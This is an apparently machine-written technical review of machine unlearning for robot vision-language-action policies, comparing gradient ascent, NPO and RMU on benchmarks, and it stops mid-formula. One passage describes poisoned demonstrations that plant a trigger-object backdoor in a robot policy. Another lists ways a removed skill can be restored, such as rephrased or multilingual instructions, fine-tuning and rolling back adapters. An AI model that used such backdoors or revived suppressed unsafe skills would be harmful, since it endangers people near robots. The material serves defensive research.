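# Machine unlearning for robot foundation models: removing unsafe skills and checking that they stay removed

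## What robot foundation models learn, and what removing a skill means

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot movements. Developers train it on recordings of many robots doing many tasks, and can then adapt it to a new arm or a new kitchen with little extra data. Along with useful skills, the network learns unwanted behavior in the recordings, such as a careless way of passing a knife. Machine unlearning means trying to remove something a network has learned without retraining it from scratch. Researchers first developed it with privacy law in mind, then applied it to language models, and are now trying it on robots.

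### From pictures and words to movement

In robotics, a policy is the network that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. Most robot foundation models are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA is a policy built on a vision-language model, a network already trained on web images and text to answer questions about pictures.

OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download, is a clear example of this design. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes three parts. An image encoder divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into patches and turns each patch into a vector. It combines two pretrained networks: SigLIP, which captures what things are, and DINOv2, which captures where they are in finer detail. A projector, a small two-layer network, converts the image vectors into the form that a language model expects for words. The backbone, the language model Llama 2,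 takes the converted vectors and the instruction and outputs an action. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) explains that the model bases each action on a single image and the instruction, with no memory of earlier steps.

The action consists of seven numbers, which give the change in the gripper's position, the change in its rotation, and whether it should open or close. These numbers are continuous, but a language model writes discrete tokens. OpenVLA's developers therefore divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentile of each number in the training data into 256 equal bins. If that range spans 5 centimetres for sideways movement, each bin is about 0.2 millimetres wide. Llama's vocabulary had only 100 free slots, so they overwrote its 256 least-used tokens with bin numbers. OpenVLA then writes each movement as a string of seven tokens. Training lowers the cross-entropy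 on those tokens alone, which means it raises the probability the model gives to the tokens that match the human demonstrator's movement. A method that makes a language model less likely to write a certain sentence can therefore run on OpenVLA with few changes, though it may not have the intended effect on the robot.

Other VLAs produce continuous numbers directly. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) presents a variant of OpenVLA that does this with a small network in place of the token output. In π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, a separate set of weights called the action expert generates a chunk of future actions by flow matching. The network starts from random numbers, predicts which direction would bring them closer to a plausible movement, takes a small step that way, and repeats. The action expert in π0.5's predecessor has 300 million of the model's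 3.3 billion parameters, according to *π0* (2024).

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, combine both formats: the model first learns actions as discrete tokens and receives its action expert in a later training stage. When it runs, it begins by writing a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates the movement from the observation and that subtask. With o for the observation, ℓ for the user's instruction, s for the subtask and a for the chunk of actions, the model splits its output distribution like this:

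π(a, s | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, s) · π(s | o, ℓ)

The part of the model that moves the arm acts on the subtask text rather than the user's instruction. An unwanted skill can therefore be in how the model chooses subtasks, in how it carries them out, or in both. A model that no longer writes the subtask "hand over the knife blade first" might still perform it if given that text by another source.

Much of the experimental work on robot unlearning uses smaller policies, because researchers can train them many times. Two examples are ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) and Diffusion Policy, neither of which contains a language model. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) taught ACT tasks such as slotting a battery into place from about 50 demonstrations (ten minutes of recording) per task, and it succeeded 80 to 90 percent of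 the time. Diffusion Policy, described in *Diffusion Policy* by Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), starts with random noise and removes a little at each of several steps until a sequence of actions remains.

| Policy | Output | Error that training lowers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | one action, as seven discrete tokens | cross-entropy on the action tokens |
| π0.5 (action expert) | chunk of continuous actions, by flow matching | squared error in the predicted direction |
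| Diffusion Policy | chunk of continuous actions, by denoising | squared error in the predicted noise |
| ACT | chunk of continuous actions, in one pass | absolute distance from the demonstrated actions |

A VLA's abilities come from two sources. It learns its movements from robot data, but much of its ability to recognise a knife or understand the word comes from web data used earlier to train its backbone, a network that *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) puts at 2 to 4 billion parameters for most current models. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Actions as Language* that ordinary fine-tuning on robot data overwrites part of this general knowledge. When they wrote the actions as plain text and trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that learns while the original weights stay frozen, the model kept over 85 percent of its base performance on visual question answering tests.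 The mixture of sources complicates unlearning because it is hard to say which examples taught a skill. In the first training phase of π0.5, 97.6 percent of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing household work, the model's intended job.

### Learning by imitation, acting in a loop

All of these policies learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task while a computer records, at each instant, what the cameras and joint sensors registered and what command the person gave. One such recording is a demonstration. Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, treats every instant as a separate prediction problem. For a VLA, training looks for the weights θ that maximise the average, over all recorded instants, of

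log π_θ(a | o, ℓ),

the log-probability of the demonstrated actions given the observation and the instruction. Nothing in this formula distinguishes a good action from a bad one. If a third of the demonstrators pass knives blade first, the policy scores best by learning to do so about a third of the time.

Behaviour modes are distinct ways of doing the same task. Chi and colleagues illustrate them with a task in which a robot must push a T-shaped block into place and can go around it on the left or the right. Diffusion Policy learned both routes and committed to one in each rollout (a single run of the policy from a starting state to the end of the task). *Behavior Uncloning* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives knife handover as an example where the choice of mode matters for safety. The robot can complete the handover blade first or handle first, so counting completed tasks does not show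 whether it presented the blade first.

Rollouts also matter because a robot's mistakes can compound. In most machine learning, test inputs don't depend on earlier outputs, but each robot action changes what the cameras show next. An early slip can therefore carry the arm into situations that no demonstration covers, where further slips are more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show that a policy that errs with probability ε on the situations its demonstrator met can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps when running on its own, rather than the Tε expected if errors did not compound. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, that is up to 10 mistakes rather than 0.1. The bound is a worst case, but some problems reach it. Continuous actions can make the problem worse.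 *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error of simple policies can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system is stable. Predicting actions in chunks helps because it leaves fewer decision points at which the policy can drift.

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, found that a policy can predict demonstrated actions well and still fail on the robot. Cowling trained ACT, Diffusion Policy, π0.5 and a small VLA called SmolVLA to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket, measured each policy's prediction error on 25 demonstrations kept out of training, and then ran 930 rollouts on the real arm. A version of Diffusion Policy had the lowest prediction error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts, and in 96 percent of them the arm never left its rest position. Measuring error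 on demonstrations cannot expose that failure, because the demonstrator always moved. The mismatch is partly an artefact, since Cowling scored the policies over different numbers of steps, and all the results come from one task on one arm. But cutting the idle opening seconds out of the training data took Diffusion Policy from 2 successes in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70, and the prediction errors gave no indication of this improvement.

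The same gap can mislead anyone who tries to remove a skill. A method may raise the prediction error on recorded unsafe actions even though the robot still performs them. A small change where two modes diverge may also alter all the robot's later actions.

### The vocabulary of unlearning

Machine unlearning took its central definition from data protection. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that their personal data be erased. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers asked whether the owner of a trained model could meet such a demand without discarding the model.

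The training data D is divided into the forget set F, whose effect someone wants to remove, and the retain set R, on which the model must still perform well. The retrained reference is a model trained in the same way on R alone. It is the standard for unlearning because F cannot have influenced its weights. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines unlearning as exact if the procedure yields the same probability distribution over models as training on R would. The definition uses a distribution because training starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so two retrainings never give identical networks.

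Large models rarely allow exact unlearning. Approximate unlearning asks only that the two distributions lie within some tolerance τ of each other:

Dist(unlearned models, retrained models) ≤ τ

One may measure the distance between weights or between behaviours. A popular choice comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation reveals about any one person's data. It requires that for every set S of possible outcomes,

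Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

and the same with the two models swapped. Here ε and δ are tolerances that the user sets. When both are close to zero, no test can reliably tell an unlearned model from a retrained one.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply these terms to robots in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*. Their forget set is a list of demonstrations, identified by episode number. For ACT and Diffusion Policy, they train the reference from scratch. For π0.5, they keep the pretrained base frozen and train only a new LoRA adapter on the retain set. Any trace of similar behaviour in the base model therefore remains in the reference too, which limits what the comparison can establish. Fully retraining a VLA for each request is seldom practical, since training OpenVLA took 14 days on 64 data-centre GPUs.

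### Three goals under one word

People who say they want a robot to unlearn something may want any of three things. A demonstrator who withdraws consent wants the influence of particular demonstrations removed, and the right test is to compare the model with the retrained reference. A manufacturer whose robot passes knives blade first wants a behaviour to stop, and will check rollouts to see whether it has. Someone worried about misuse wants the ability removed, so that the robot cannot perform the skill even when given different instructions or lightly retrained. To test for this, evaluators compare the effort needed to restore the skill with the effort needed to teach it to a policy that never had it. Suppression means that a behaviour has stopped but the model could still easily produce it.

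Researchers working on language models have debated these distinctions. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for removing the influence of training data, judged against a retrained reference model. They would call most other work suppression, editing or refusal, and they object that many benchmarks reward refusal, so a model that declines every question appears to have forgotten everything. The survey *SoK* (2025) divides methods by intent into removal and suppression, and treats suppression as more practical because thorough removal is hard to scale and harder to guarantee. Bogen and colleagues make a similar distinction and warn that deleting every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data would not guarantee that an image model never draws him, since such models generalise beyond their examples.

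The knife shows how the goals come apart. Imagine a policy trained on 200 recorded handovers, 60 of them blade first.

The manufacturer could delete the 60 recordings and retrain. This is perfect unlearning in the formal sense, because the deleted recordings have no influence on the new policy. But the dangerous behaviour would still be possible, because the other recordings teach the policy to grip objects by their handles and to hold out a spoon. If a knife lies with its handle towards the robot, the policy may grip the handle and extend its arm, with the blade pointing at the person.

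Or the manufacturer could edit the existing weights until the robot offers the handle in every trial. Wang and colleagues tested this kind of edit on a real arm. The behaviour would have stopped, but the 60 demonstrations may still have left a detectable mark on the network. Li and colleagues used a cup-placing task to measure this gap between stopping a behaviour and removing the traces of its training data. The ability may also survive, because each component of a blade-first handover belongs to some harmless task that the edit had to preserve.

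A cruder edit could damage the policy's control around knives so badly that it can't pick one up. This would remove the targeted behaviour, but the edit would fail the formal standard because the policy would behave very differently from the retrained reference, which handles knives competently.

The only link between the goals that holds in general is that a robot that has lost an ability no longer shows the behaviour. Yoon and colleagues' preferred definition is therefore not a complete test for safety, although it is sound for consent and privacy. A retrained reference shows a developer what the policy would have been without certain demonstrations, but someone still has to run the robot to find out whether that policy is safe.

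### What makes a skill unsafe

An unsafe skill is one that is likely to cause injury or damage when performed with a given object, near given people or in a given setting. A few motions, such as a fast swing of a heavy arm, are dangerous almost anywhere. More often the motion is ordinary and the danger depends on the circumstances. Tipping a jug, for example, can fill a glass or soak a power strip. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the robot carries a cup and lets it go in every demonstration, and the unwanted ones differ only in that the release point is slightly off and the cup topples. *VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) gives the example of a robot that grasps a red cup when told to pick up the blue one. This is a nuisance with cups, but the same error with two bottles of medicine could poison someone.

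Because the harm lies in the combination, a developer cannot specify the forget set by motion alone and has to judge which cases belong in it. Reasonable people may disagree about whether a robot that must not offer a blade should also refuse to offer a screwdriver, or scissors point first. They may also disagree about whether it should lay a knife down for a cook who asks for the blade to face away from both of them. Yoon and colleagues describe the same difficulty in language models, where forgetting how to make a bomb might mean losing a set of step-by-step instructions or a good part of chemistry. Ranjan and Polyzou address it by adding a boundary set to the usual forget and retain sets. The boundary set contains scenes and instructions that closely resemble the forbidden ones but must go on working, so that training penalises an edit that spreads too far. This makes the developer's judgement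 explicit, but the developer still has to decide where the boundary lies.

### Who might bring a skill back

How thorough a removal has to be depends on who might undo it. Three parties matter, and they differ in what they can touch.

An owner may fine-tune the robot for innocent reasons. OpenVLA showed that LoRA makes fine-tuning possible on consumer graphics cards, so a household or a small firm could teach its robot to lay the table. Even safe demonstrations change how the network behaves, and Yoon and colleagues cite work on language models in which small amounts of further fine-tuning brought back supposedly forgotten material. If a removed skill returned this way, the owner would have no reason to suspect it.

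A user who can only give instructions, without access to the weights, can still rephrase a request, switch languages or break a forbidden task into permitted steps. Paraphrases and multilingual queries have often recovered suppressed answers from language models. A policy like π0.5, which acts on short subtasks, may be similarly vulnerable if the user can influence those subtasks.

Someone who holds the weights can do all of this, and can also fine-tune on purpose, round the weights to lower precision, or alter the network's internal signals as it runs. Ranjan and Polyzou make their edits through adapters, and count it as an advantage that an operator can roll them back at deployment. Anyone who receives the adapter as a separate file can also roll back the edits, and may not need the other methods.

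No unlearning method can also stop someone who has the weights from teaching the model the skill again. In Cowling's experiments, π0.5 started from its pretrained weights and, with just 12 demonstrations of the ball task, succeeded in 16 of 40 rollouts. ACT, trained from scratch, succeeded in 1 of 40.

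## Applying language-model unlearning methods to robot policies

Most attempts to edit a skill out of a robot policy start from four methods developed for language models: gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a retain term, negative preference optimization (NPO) and representation misdirection unlearning (RMU). All four fine-tune the model on the forget set, either to raise its error on that data or to disrupt its internal activations. In tests on robot policies, these methods have often ruined useful skills or left the unwanted one partly working.

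### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training lowers a model's error on its examples. Gradient ascent runs the same procedure in reverse on the forget set. At each step the developer takes a batch of forget examples, each with an input x and an unwanted output y. The loss on an example is the cross-entropy, −log π_θ(y | x). The developer computes the gradient of this loss and moves the weights θ a little way in the direction that raises it. This amounts to minimising

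L_GA(θ) = E_F[ log π_θ(y | x) ],

where E_F is the average over the forget set. The reasoning is that training on these examples moved the weights one way, so moving them back should give something like a model that never trained on them.

Gradient ascent has no natural end point, because the loss it increases, −log p, grows without limit as the token's probability p approaches zero. The model computes p from a score, and the derivative of log p with respect to that score is 1 − p. The gradient on an unwanted token's score therefore grows in magnitude from 0.1 when p is 0.9 to 0.99 when p is 0.01. As a result, ascent applies the largest gradients to examples the model has already unlearned, and because all of the model's abilities share the same weights, these updates damage its other abilities too.

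Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the damage caused by gradient ascent catastrophic collapse. They used TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, and tried to remove what a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had learned about some of them. They measured forgetting by comparing the edited model with a reference model retrained without those authors. When they removed 1 percent of the authors, the model edited by gradient ascent came closest to the reference at the sixth step, then quickly moved away from it. Models edited for longer wrote gibberish. Stopping early avoids the worst of this, but the best stopping point varied from case to case, and they found no pattern they could use to predict it.

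A very large error on the forget set is the wrong target for unlearning. A model retrained without that set would have only a moderate error on it, because it would have learned similar things from other examples.

### Adding a retain term

The usual remedy is to train on the retain set at the same time:

L(θ) = E_F[ log π_θ(y | x) ] − λ · E_R[ log π_θ(y | x) ]

The term with λ is ordinary training on the examples to keep, and λ sets its weight. Many papers call this combination gradient difference, or GradDiff. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) describes a common alternative, a penalty on the KL divergence between the edited model and the original. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

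A retain term protects the abilities that the retain set covers, and protects others only by chance. It also leaves the forget term at full strength. On the 1 percent TOFU task, gradient ascent with a retain term peaked at the sixth step, as plain gradient ascent did, and then declined just as drastically.

### Negative preference optimization

NPO, which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a fix, keeps the direction of gradient ascent but weakens the push on each example as the model unlearns it. They derived it from direct preference optimization, a way of training language models on pairs of answers in which one answer is preferred and the other rejected. In unlearning, every forget example supplies a rejected answer and nothing supplies a preferred one, so they dropped the preferred half of the formula. Let r be the new probability of the unwanted output divided by its old probability:

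r = π_θ(y | x) / π_original(y | x)

The loss is then

L_NPO(θ) = (2/b) · E_F[ log(1 + r^b) ].

Here b is a positive number that the developer chooses. It acts as an inverse temperature, so a small b corresponds to a high temperature. This loss cannot fall below zero, whereas the gradient-ascent loss can fall forever. Its gradient is

∇L_NPO = E_F[ w · ∇log π_θ(y | x) ], with w = 2r^b / (1 + r^b),

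which is the gradient of plain ascent multiplied by a weight w on each example.

With b = 1, the weight is 1 at the start, when r = 1. When the probability has fallen to a tenth of its old value, the weight is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18, and at a hundredth it is about 0.02. Plain gradient ascent keeps the weight at 1 throughout. With a smaller b, the weight falls more slowly. For example, with b = 0.1, it is still 0.89 when r has fallen to 0.1. As b approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

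Zhang and colleagues prove that, in logistic regression with nearly independent examples, the distance gradient ascent moves the weights grows in proportion to the number of steps, while for NPO it grows with the logarithm of that number. On TOFU, NPO with a retain term was the only method they tried that forgot 10 percent of the fictitious authors and kept the model useful. With a heavier retain term, it did the same for 50 and 90 percent.

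The retain term also improved forgetting, up to a point. They conjecture that it preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model writes fluent biographies with the wrong details. That is a good outcome for a biography, but the robot equivalent would be a smooth, competent movement to the wrong place, which is the fault that unlearning is meant to remove in Li and colleagues' cup task.

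### Representation misdirection

RMU changes the signals inside the network and leaves the output probabilities out of the formula. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it (also under the name CUT) to remove knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or digital weapons. The developer picks one layer of the network and draws a random direction u of length 1, which then stays fixed. Writing h_θ(x) for the vector of activations at that layer, training minimises

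L_RMU(θ) = E_F ‖h_θ(x) − c·u‖² + α · E_R ‖h_θ(x) − h_original(x)‖².

The term averaged over F pushes the activations for every forget example towards the same arbitrary point, at a distance c from the origin. Later layers then receive a meaningless signal whenever a forbidden topic comes up. The term averaged over R, weighted by α, keeps the activations for retained examples where they were. As *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains, the developer chooses which layers may change, so that earlier layers can learn to produce the new activations. Because the loss is a sum of squared distances, it has a minimum where training can settle.

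The method works well on language models, as judged by accuracy on test questions. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a close variant that adds c·u to the original activations instead of replacing them. On the model Zephyr-7B, accuracy on hazardous four-choice questions fell from 54.4 to 25.6 percent, about what guessing would give. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.4 to 55.9 percent. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that newer methods achieve lower accuracy on hazardous questions than RMU, with slightly higher MMLU scores.

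Huu-Tien and colleagues focused on where the activations go. A random direction almost never lines up with a meaningful one. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, their bound puts the chance that it overlaps a given concept's direction by more than 0.1 at below three in a billion. When they replaced the random direction with one associated with truthful answers, the model still lost the hazardous knowledge and also scored higher on a test of truthfulness. The choice of direction therefore affects what the model does after unlearning. A random direction tends to make a language model produce incoherent text, whereas the remaining layers of a VLA turn whatever activations reach them into a movement.

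### What changes with motor commands

OpenVLA's action tokens represent positions on a scale, but cross-entropy treats them as unrelated categories. In an invented example, a demonstrated sideways movement falls in bin 140 of 256, each bin is 0.2 millimetres wide, and the policy gives bin 140 a probability of 0.90. An unlearning run then moves most of that probability to bin 141, leaving bin 140 with 0.05. The token loss rises from 0.11 to 3.00, yet the arm moves only 0.2 millimetres further. The loss would be the same if the probability had moved to bin 20, which would change the movement by more than 2 centimetres.

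Gradient ascent is likely to shift probability to a neighbouring bin, which barely changes the motion. When it lowers one token's score, it raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, and the second most likely token is probably a neighbour. NPO would then stop too early. In the example, r is about 0.056, so with b = 1 the weight has dropped to about 0.1. If the same thing happens to all three position tokens, r falls below 0.0002 and NPO nearly stops, although the position has moved only about a third of a millimetre.

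This argument has limits. Small shifts can add up, since a hundred steps of 0.2 millimetres in one direction make 2 centimetres, although the policy receives a new image at each step and may correct the drift. The gripper is an exception, because a change from "closed" to "open" drops whatever the robot is holding. Still, higher token accuracy does not always mean more accurate movement in practice. In *Enhancing Linguistic Generalization of VLA* (2026), a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on more varied instructions predicted the exact bin slightly less often than the original, but came within five bins significantly more often.

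In policies that output continuous numbers, gradient ascent can increase the error without limit. OpenVLA can only choose among its 256 bins, so its commands stay within the range of the training data however large the token loss becomes. For a regression policy predicting a single number with a squared-error loss and a step size of 0.01, each step of ascent multiplies the error by 1.02, so after 500 steps the error is about 20,000 times as large. With an absolute-error loss, as in ACT, the size of the gradient stays constant, so the error grows linearly, still without limit. On a real arm, the controller clips extreme commands, so the arm would run at its limits.

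Diffusion and flow policies don't directly provide the probability that gradient ascent and NPO need. To train a diffusion policy, developers mix a demonstrated action a with random noise ε,

z_t = √ᾱ_t · a + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where ᾱ_t sets the mixture at noise level t. The network ε_θ then learns to recover the noise from the mixture and the observation o. As *Towards Human-level Intelligence via Human-like Whole-Body Manipulation* (2025) sets out, training lowers the squared error

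‖ε_θ(z_t | o, t) − ε‖².

This noise-prediction error, or its flow-matching counterpart, has to be used in place of the likelihood. Gradient ascent then makes the network bad at recovering noise from the forget demonstrations. In a rollout, however, the policy starts from fresh noise and takes many small steps, and a higher average error doesn't determine where those steps end. In an extreme case, Li and colleagues found that gradient ascent on Diffusion Policy moved the forget loss 32 times as far towards its target as ordinary fine-tuning did, but the robot's actions did not change at all. Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2025) found a related problem with images in *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, where general-purpose unlearning methods were either unstable or failed to unlearn.

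A stand-in loss also makes NPO's braking weight depend on how the developer combines the errors. One natural substitute for the probability ratio is r = exp(−(new loss − old loss)). Suppose a chunk has 50 actions of seven numbers each, and the error on each number rises by 0.01. Averaging the 350 errors gives an r of 0.99 and a weight still about 1, while summing them gives an r of 0.03 and a weight of about 0.06, even though the policy and its movements are the same. Adjusting b can compensate, but b then needs retuning for every robot and every action format.

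The last difference is that a robot policy can still be dangerous after a successful edit. Nonsense from a language model about a forbidden topic is fairly harmless, but a policy sends the motors a command at every step, and none of these four objectives makes that command safe.

### The robomimic comparison

Li and colleagues ran the broadest head-to-head test. They used Can, a robomimic benchmark task in which a simulated arm picks up a can and puts it in a bin. Their training set had 240 demonstrations, including 60 they constructed to resemble a poorer operator's work. They trained behaviour-cloning policies from scratch on the full set, applied 14 methods with identical budgets to remove the influence of those 60, and evaluated the resulting policies over 500 rollouts.

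Their main score is recovery, the share of the gap in task success that an edit closes:

recovery = (S_edited − S_original) / (S_retrained − S_original)

S is the success rate, and the retrained policy was trained only on the 180 clean demonstrations. If the original policy succeeded in 30 percent of rollouts and the retrained one in 60 percent, a recovery of +33 percent would mean a success rate of about 40 percent. A recovery of −68 percent would mean about 10 percent, and −101 percent would mean that the robot never succeeded.

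| Method | Recovery on Can |
| --- | --- |
| Redirect (Li and colleagues' own method) | +12 to +33% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set (control) | −3.5% |
| NPO | −68% |
| SimNPO (a simplified NPO) | −85% |
| RMU | −101% |
| NegGrad+ (ascent with a retain term) | −101% |
| Gradient ascent, SCRUB and relabelling (earlier batch) | −46 to −130% |

Redirect, which trains the policy to perform clean actions in place of the bad ones, was the only method with a positive score. RMU, NegGrad+ and two others all scored exactly −101 percent, presumably because their policies no longer succeeded at all. Li and colleagues write that every alternative to redirect lowered success by 68 to 101 percent, but in their table the fine-tuning control barely changed on average, and results in the earlier batch varied more widely in both directions.

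The measurement is also noisy. The control averaged −3.5 percent, but its individual training runs ranged from −36 to +49 percent. Redirect's whole range falls within that span, so its lead over plain fine-tuning is less certain than the averages suggest. NPO and RMU fall well outside the span, so their failure is unlikely to be due to chance.

Poor tuning could have explained this result instead, since Li and colleagues were comparing other people's methods with their own. They searched for better settings for each method across 32 configurations, adding a penalty from redirect that they call a proximity tether, and tested the finalists in 500 rollouts on two training runs each. The best version of NPO improved to −31 percent, with a success rate of about 17 percent, and the best version of gradient ascent reached −70 percent. Stronger tethers helped every time, but no baseline scored above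 zero. An unedited policy scores exactly zero, so if the tether works by limiting how far the policy can move, part of the improvement reflects a smaller edit.

Recovery measures how well the policy performs the task, which is only an indirect measure of what a safety team wants to know. The scores show that these methods broke the policy, but not whether it lost the less skilled operator's style before it lost its other learned behavior.

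These numbers also may not transfer directly to large VLAs. The robomimic policies were small, were trained only on these 240 demonstrations, and performed a single task. The forget and retain demonstrations showed the same can, the same bin and nearly the same motions, so training against the forget set was bound to damage what the policies had learned from the retain set. In a VLA, an unsafe task may have its own instruction and objects, which would make it easier to separate from other tasks. A VLA's broad pretraining might help it withstand an imprecise edit, but it might also help the unwanted skill survive. The type of fault matters too. When Li and colleagues corrupted demonstrations with zero-mean random noise, plain fine-tuning beat every other method they tested.

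The results look different in their real-arm trials with π0.5, where gradient ascent raised success at placing the cup from 2 to 8 out of 20, but fine-tuning on clean demonstrations alone reached 18.

### Tests on larger policies

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, ran all four methods on OpenVLA-OFT, a large VLA adapted from OpenVLA to output continuous actions. The tasks came from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household manipulation. Each edit prohibited one task, such as placing a wine bottle on a rack, and used the other tasks in the same group as the retain set. The original policy started the prohibited task, and the edited policy took over early or midway through.

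| Method | Completed the prohibited task | Physical incidents | Commands at the controller's limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original policy | 99.7% | 12.1% | 0% |
| Gradient ascent | 12.2% | 16.3% | 100% |
| Ascent with a retain term | 11.7% | 27.5% | 99.4% |
| NPO with a retain term | 31.9% | 19.9% | 46.9% |
| RMU | 50.6% | 14.4% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of episodes, and the incidents are events such as dropping an object. Gradient ascent sent commands to the controller's limits in every episode, as one would expect from a loss with no upper bound, even though it looks effective in the first column. It also reduced success on the permitted tasks to zero at every checkpoint that Liu and colleagues sampled. With a retain term, it succeeded on permitted tasks 34.2 percent of the time in one group and 41.7 percent in another, compared with 99.2 and 94.2 percent for the original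 policy. NPO and RMU kept most of the permitted skills but stopped the prohibited task less often.

The incident rate matters as much for safety as the completion rate. Gradient ascent with a retain term left the prohibited task unfinished in most episodes, but it more than doubled the rate of incidents. If a robot lets go of the bottle halfway through the forbidden placement, a test that counts only completions would record the unlearning as a success.

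Having the edited policies take over midway also exposed failures that a normal test would miss. In a task that involved turning on a stove, some edited policies never turned it on when they started from the beginning, but they did in nearly every episode when they took over early and in every episode when they took over midway. The edit had changed how the policies began the task but left the rest of the skill in place.

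RMU had the weakest result on the prohibited tasks but did much better in another of Liu and colleagues' experiments, where poisoned demonstrations had taught the policy to carry out an attacker's goal when a certain object was present. The unedited policy reached that goal in 87.5 percent of episodes. After RMU, it never reached the goal, caused no incidents and issued no commands at the limits. Both versions of ascent and NPO also stopped the attack completely, but they saturated the controller in every episode and caused incidents in 22.5 to 40 percent of episodes.

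The difference may come from how easily the network can distinguish the forget examples from the rest. A trigger object changes the image, while some prohibited LIBERO tasks share a scene with permitted ones and differ mainly in the instruction, which VLAs sometimes ignore. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the robomimic result, where RMU failed completely on two sets of demonstrations that looked almost alike.

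Gradient ascent has done badly on other large policies too. In *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline against a different fault, state hallucination. It cut task success from 26 percent to zero on OpenVLA and from 41.9 to 4.8 percent on π0.5.

NPO's results are more mixed. Ranjan and Polyzou report 74 percent task success for NPO on OpenVLA, compared with 40 percent for gradient ascent. That is far better than NPO's robomimic score would suggest. Their OpenVLA policy outputs discrete tokens, so NPO could use a true probability ratio and the commands could not go out of range. Their forget sets also came from a more varied collection of robot data. Nobody has yet varied the action format and the overlap between forget and retain sets separately, so it isn't clear which explains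 the better result.

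## Unlearning in the vision, grounding and action layers

Researchers designed gradient ascent, NPO and RMU for text-only language models. A VLA also has an image encoder and a projector, and an unsafe behaviour may depend on either. VLA-Forget (Ranjan and Polyzou, April 2026) therefore edits a few layers in the encoder, then the projector, then a few layers in the backbone that outputs the action tokens. In their tests, it kept more useful skill than NPO and allowed slightly fewer forbidden actions. It is less clear that editing all three parts explains the improvement, or that the tests measured what a robot would do.

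### Choosing which layers to edit

Several faults could make a robot grasp the red cup when the user asks for the blue one. The encoder may respond to a visual cue that often accompanied the red cup in training. The projector may link the colours to the wrong words. Or the backbone may have learned to select the red cup in such scenes, whatever the instruction. Ranjan and Polyzou argue that editing only the encoder could remove its response to the cue but leave the backbone's learned preference, while editing only the backbone could leave the faulty perception. They score the layers in each part and edit those with the highest scores, without diagnosing which fault a given policy has.

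For each layer l, they compute the gradient g_f of the error on the forget set and the gradient g_r of the error on the retain set. In the encoder and projector, the score is

φ(l) = ‖g_f‖ / (‖θ_l‖ + ε) · (1 − cos(g_f, g_r))^α

Here ‖θ_l‖ is the size of the layer's weights, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and α is 1 in their settings. The first factor is large when a small relative change to the layer would strongly affect the forget error. The second depends on the angle between the forget and retain gradients. If they point the same way, this factor is 0 and so is the score, because raising the forget error would also raise the retain error. If they point in opposite directions, the factor is 2, and the same edit would raise the forget error and lower the retain error.

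In the backbone, they use a simpler ratio:

Sig(l) = ‖g_f‖ / (‖g_r‖ + ε)

This ratio ignores the gradients' directions, and it can favour layers that have little effect on the forget error. A layer with gradients of size 0.3 and 0.1 scores 3, while a layer with gradients of size 2 and 1 scores only 2, even though an equally small edit to the second layer could change the forget error nearly seven times as much.

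Their settings select two encoder layers, two projector layers, and three or four backbone layers. OpenVLA's projector has only two layers, so the score has little effect on which projector layers are selected.

A large gradient shows where a small change would alter the output, which may not be where the network stores the behaviour. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) fed two VLAs altered instructions and used gradients to estimate how much restoring the original activations at a given layer would improve the predicted movement. They then restored the activations at the layers selected using these estimates and measured the improvement directly, which takes much more computation. The estimates closely matched the measurements for GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's VLA for humanoid robots, but not for π0.5. VLA-Forget takes gradients with respect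 to weights rather than activations, so the finding doesn't apply to it directly. Still, Ranjan and Polyzou's ablations include no comparison with randomly chosen layers, which would show whether their scores help.

### The four losses

VLA-Forget minimises a sum of four terms:

L = L_retain + λ_feat · L_feat − λ_f · L_forget − λ_m · L_mismatch

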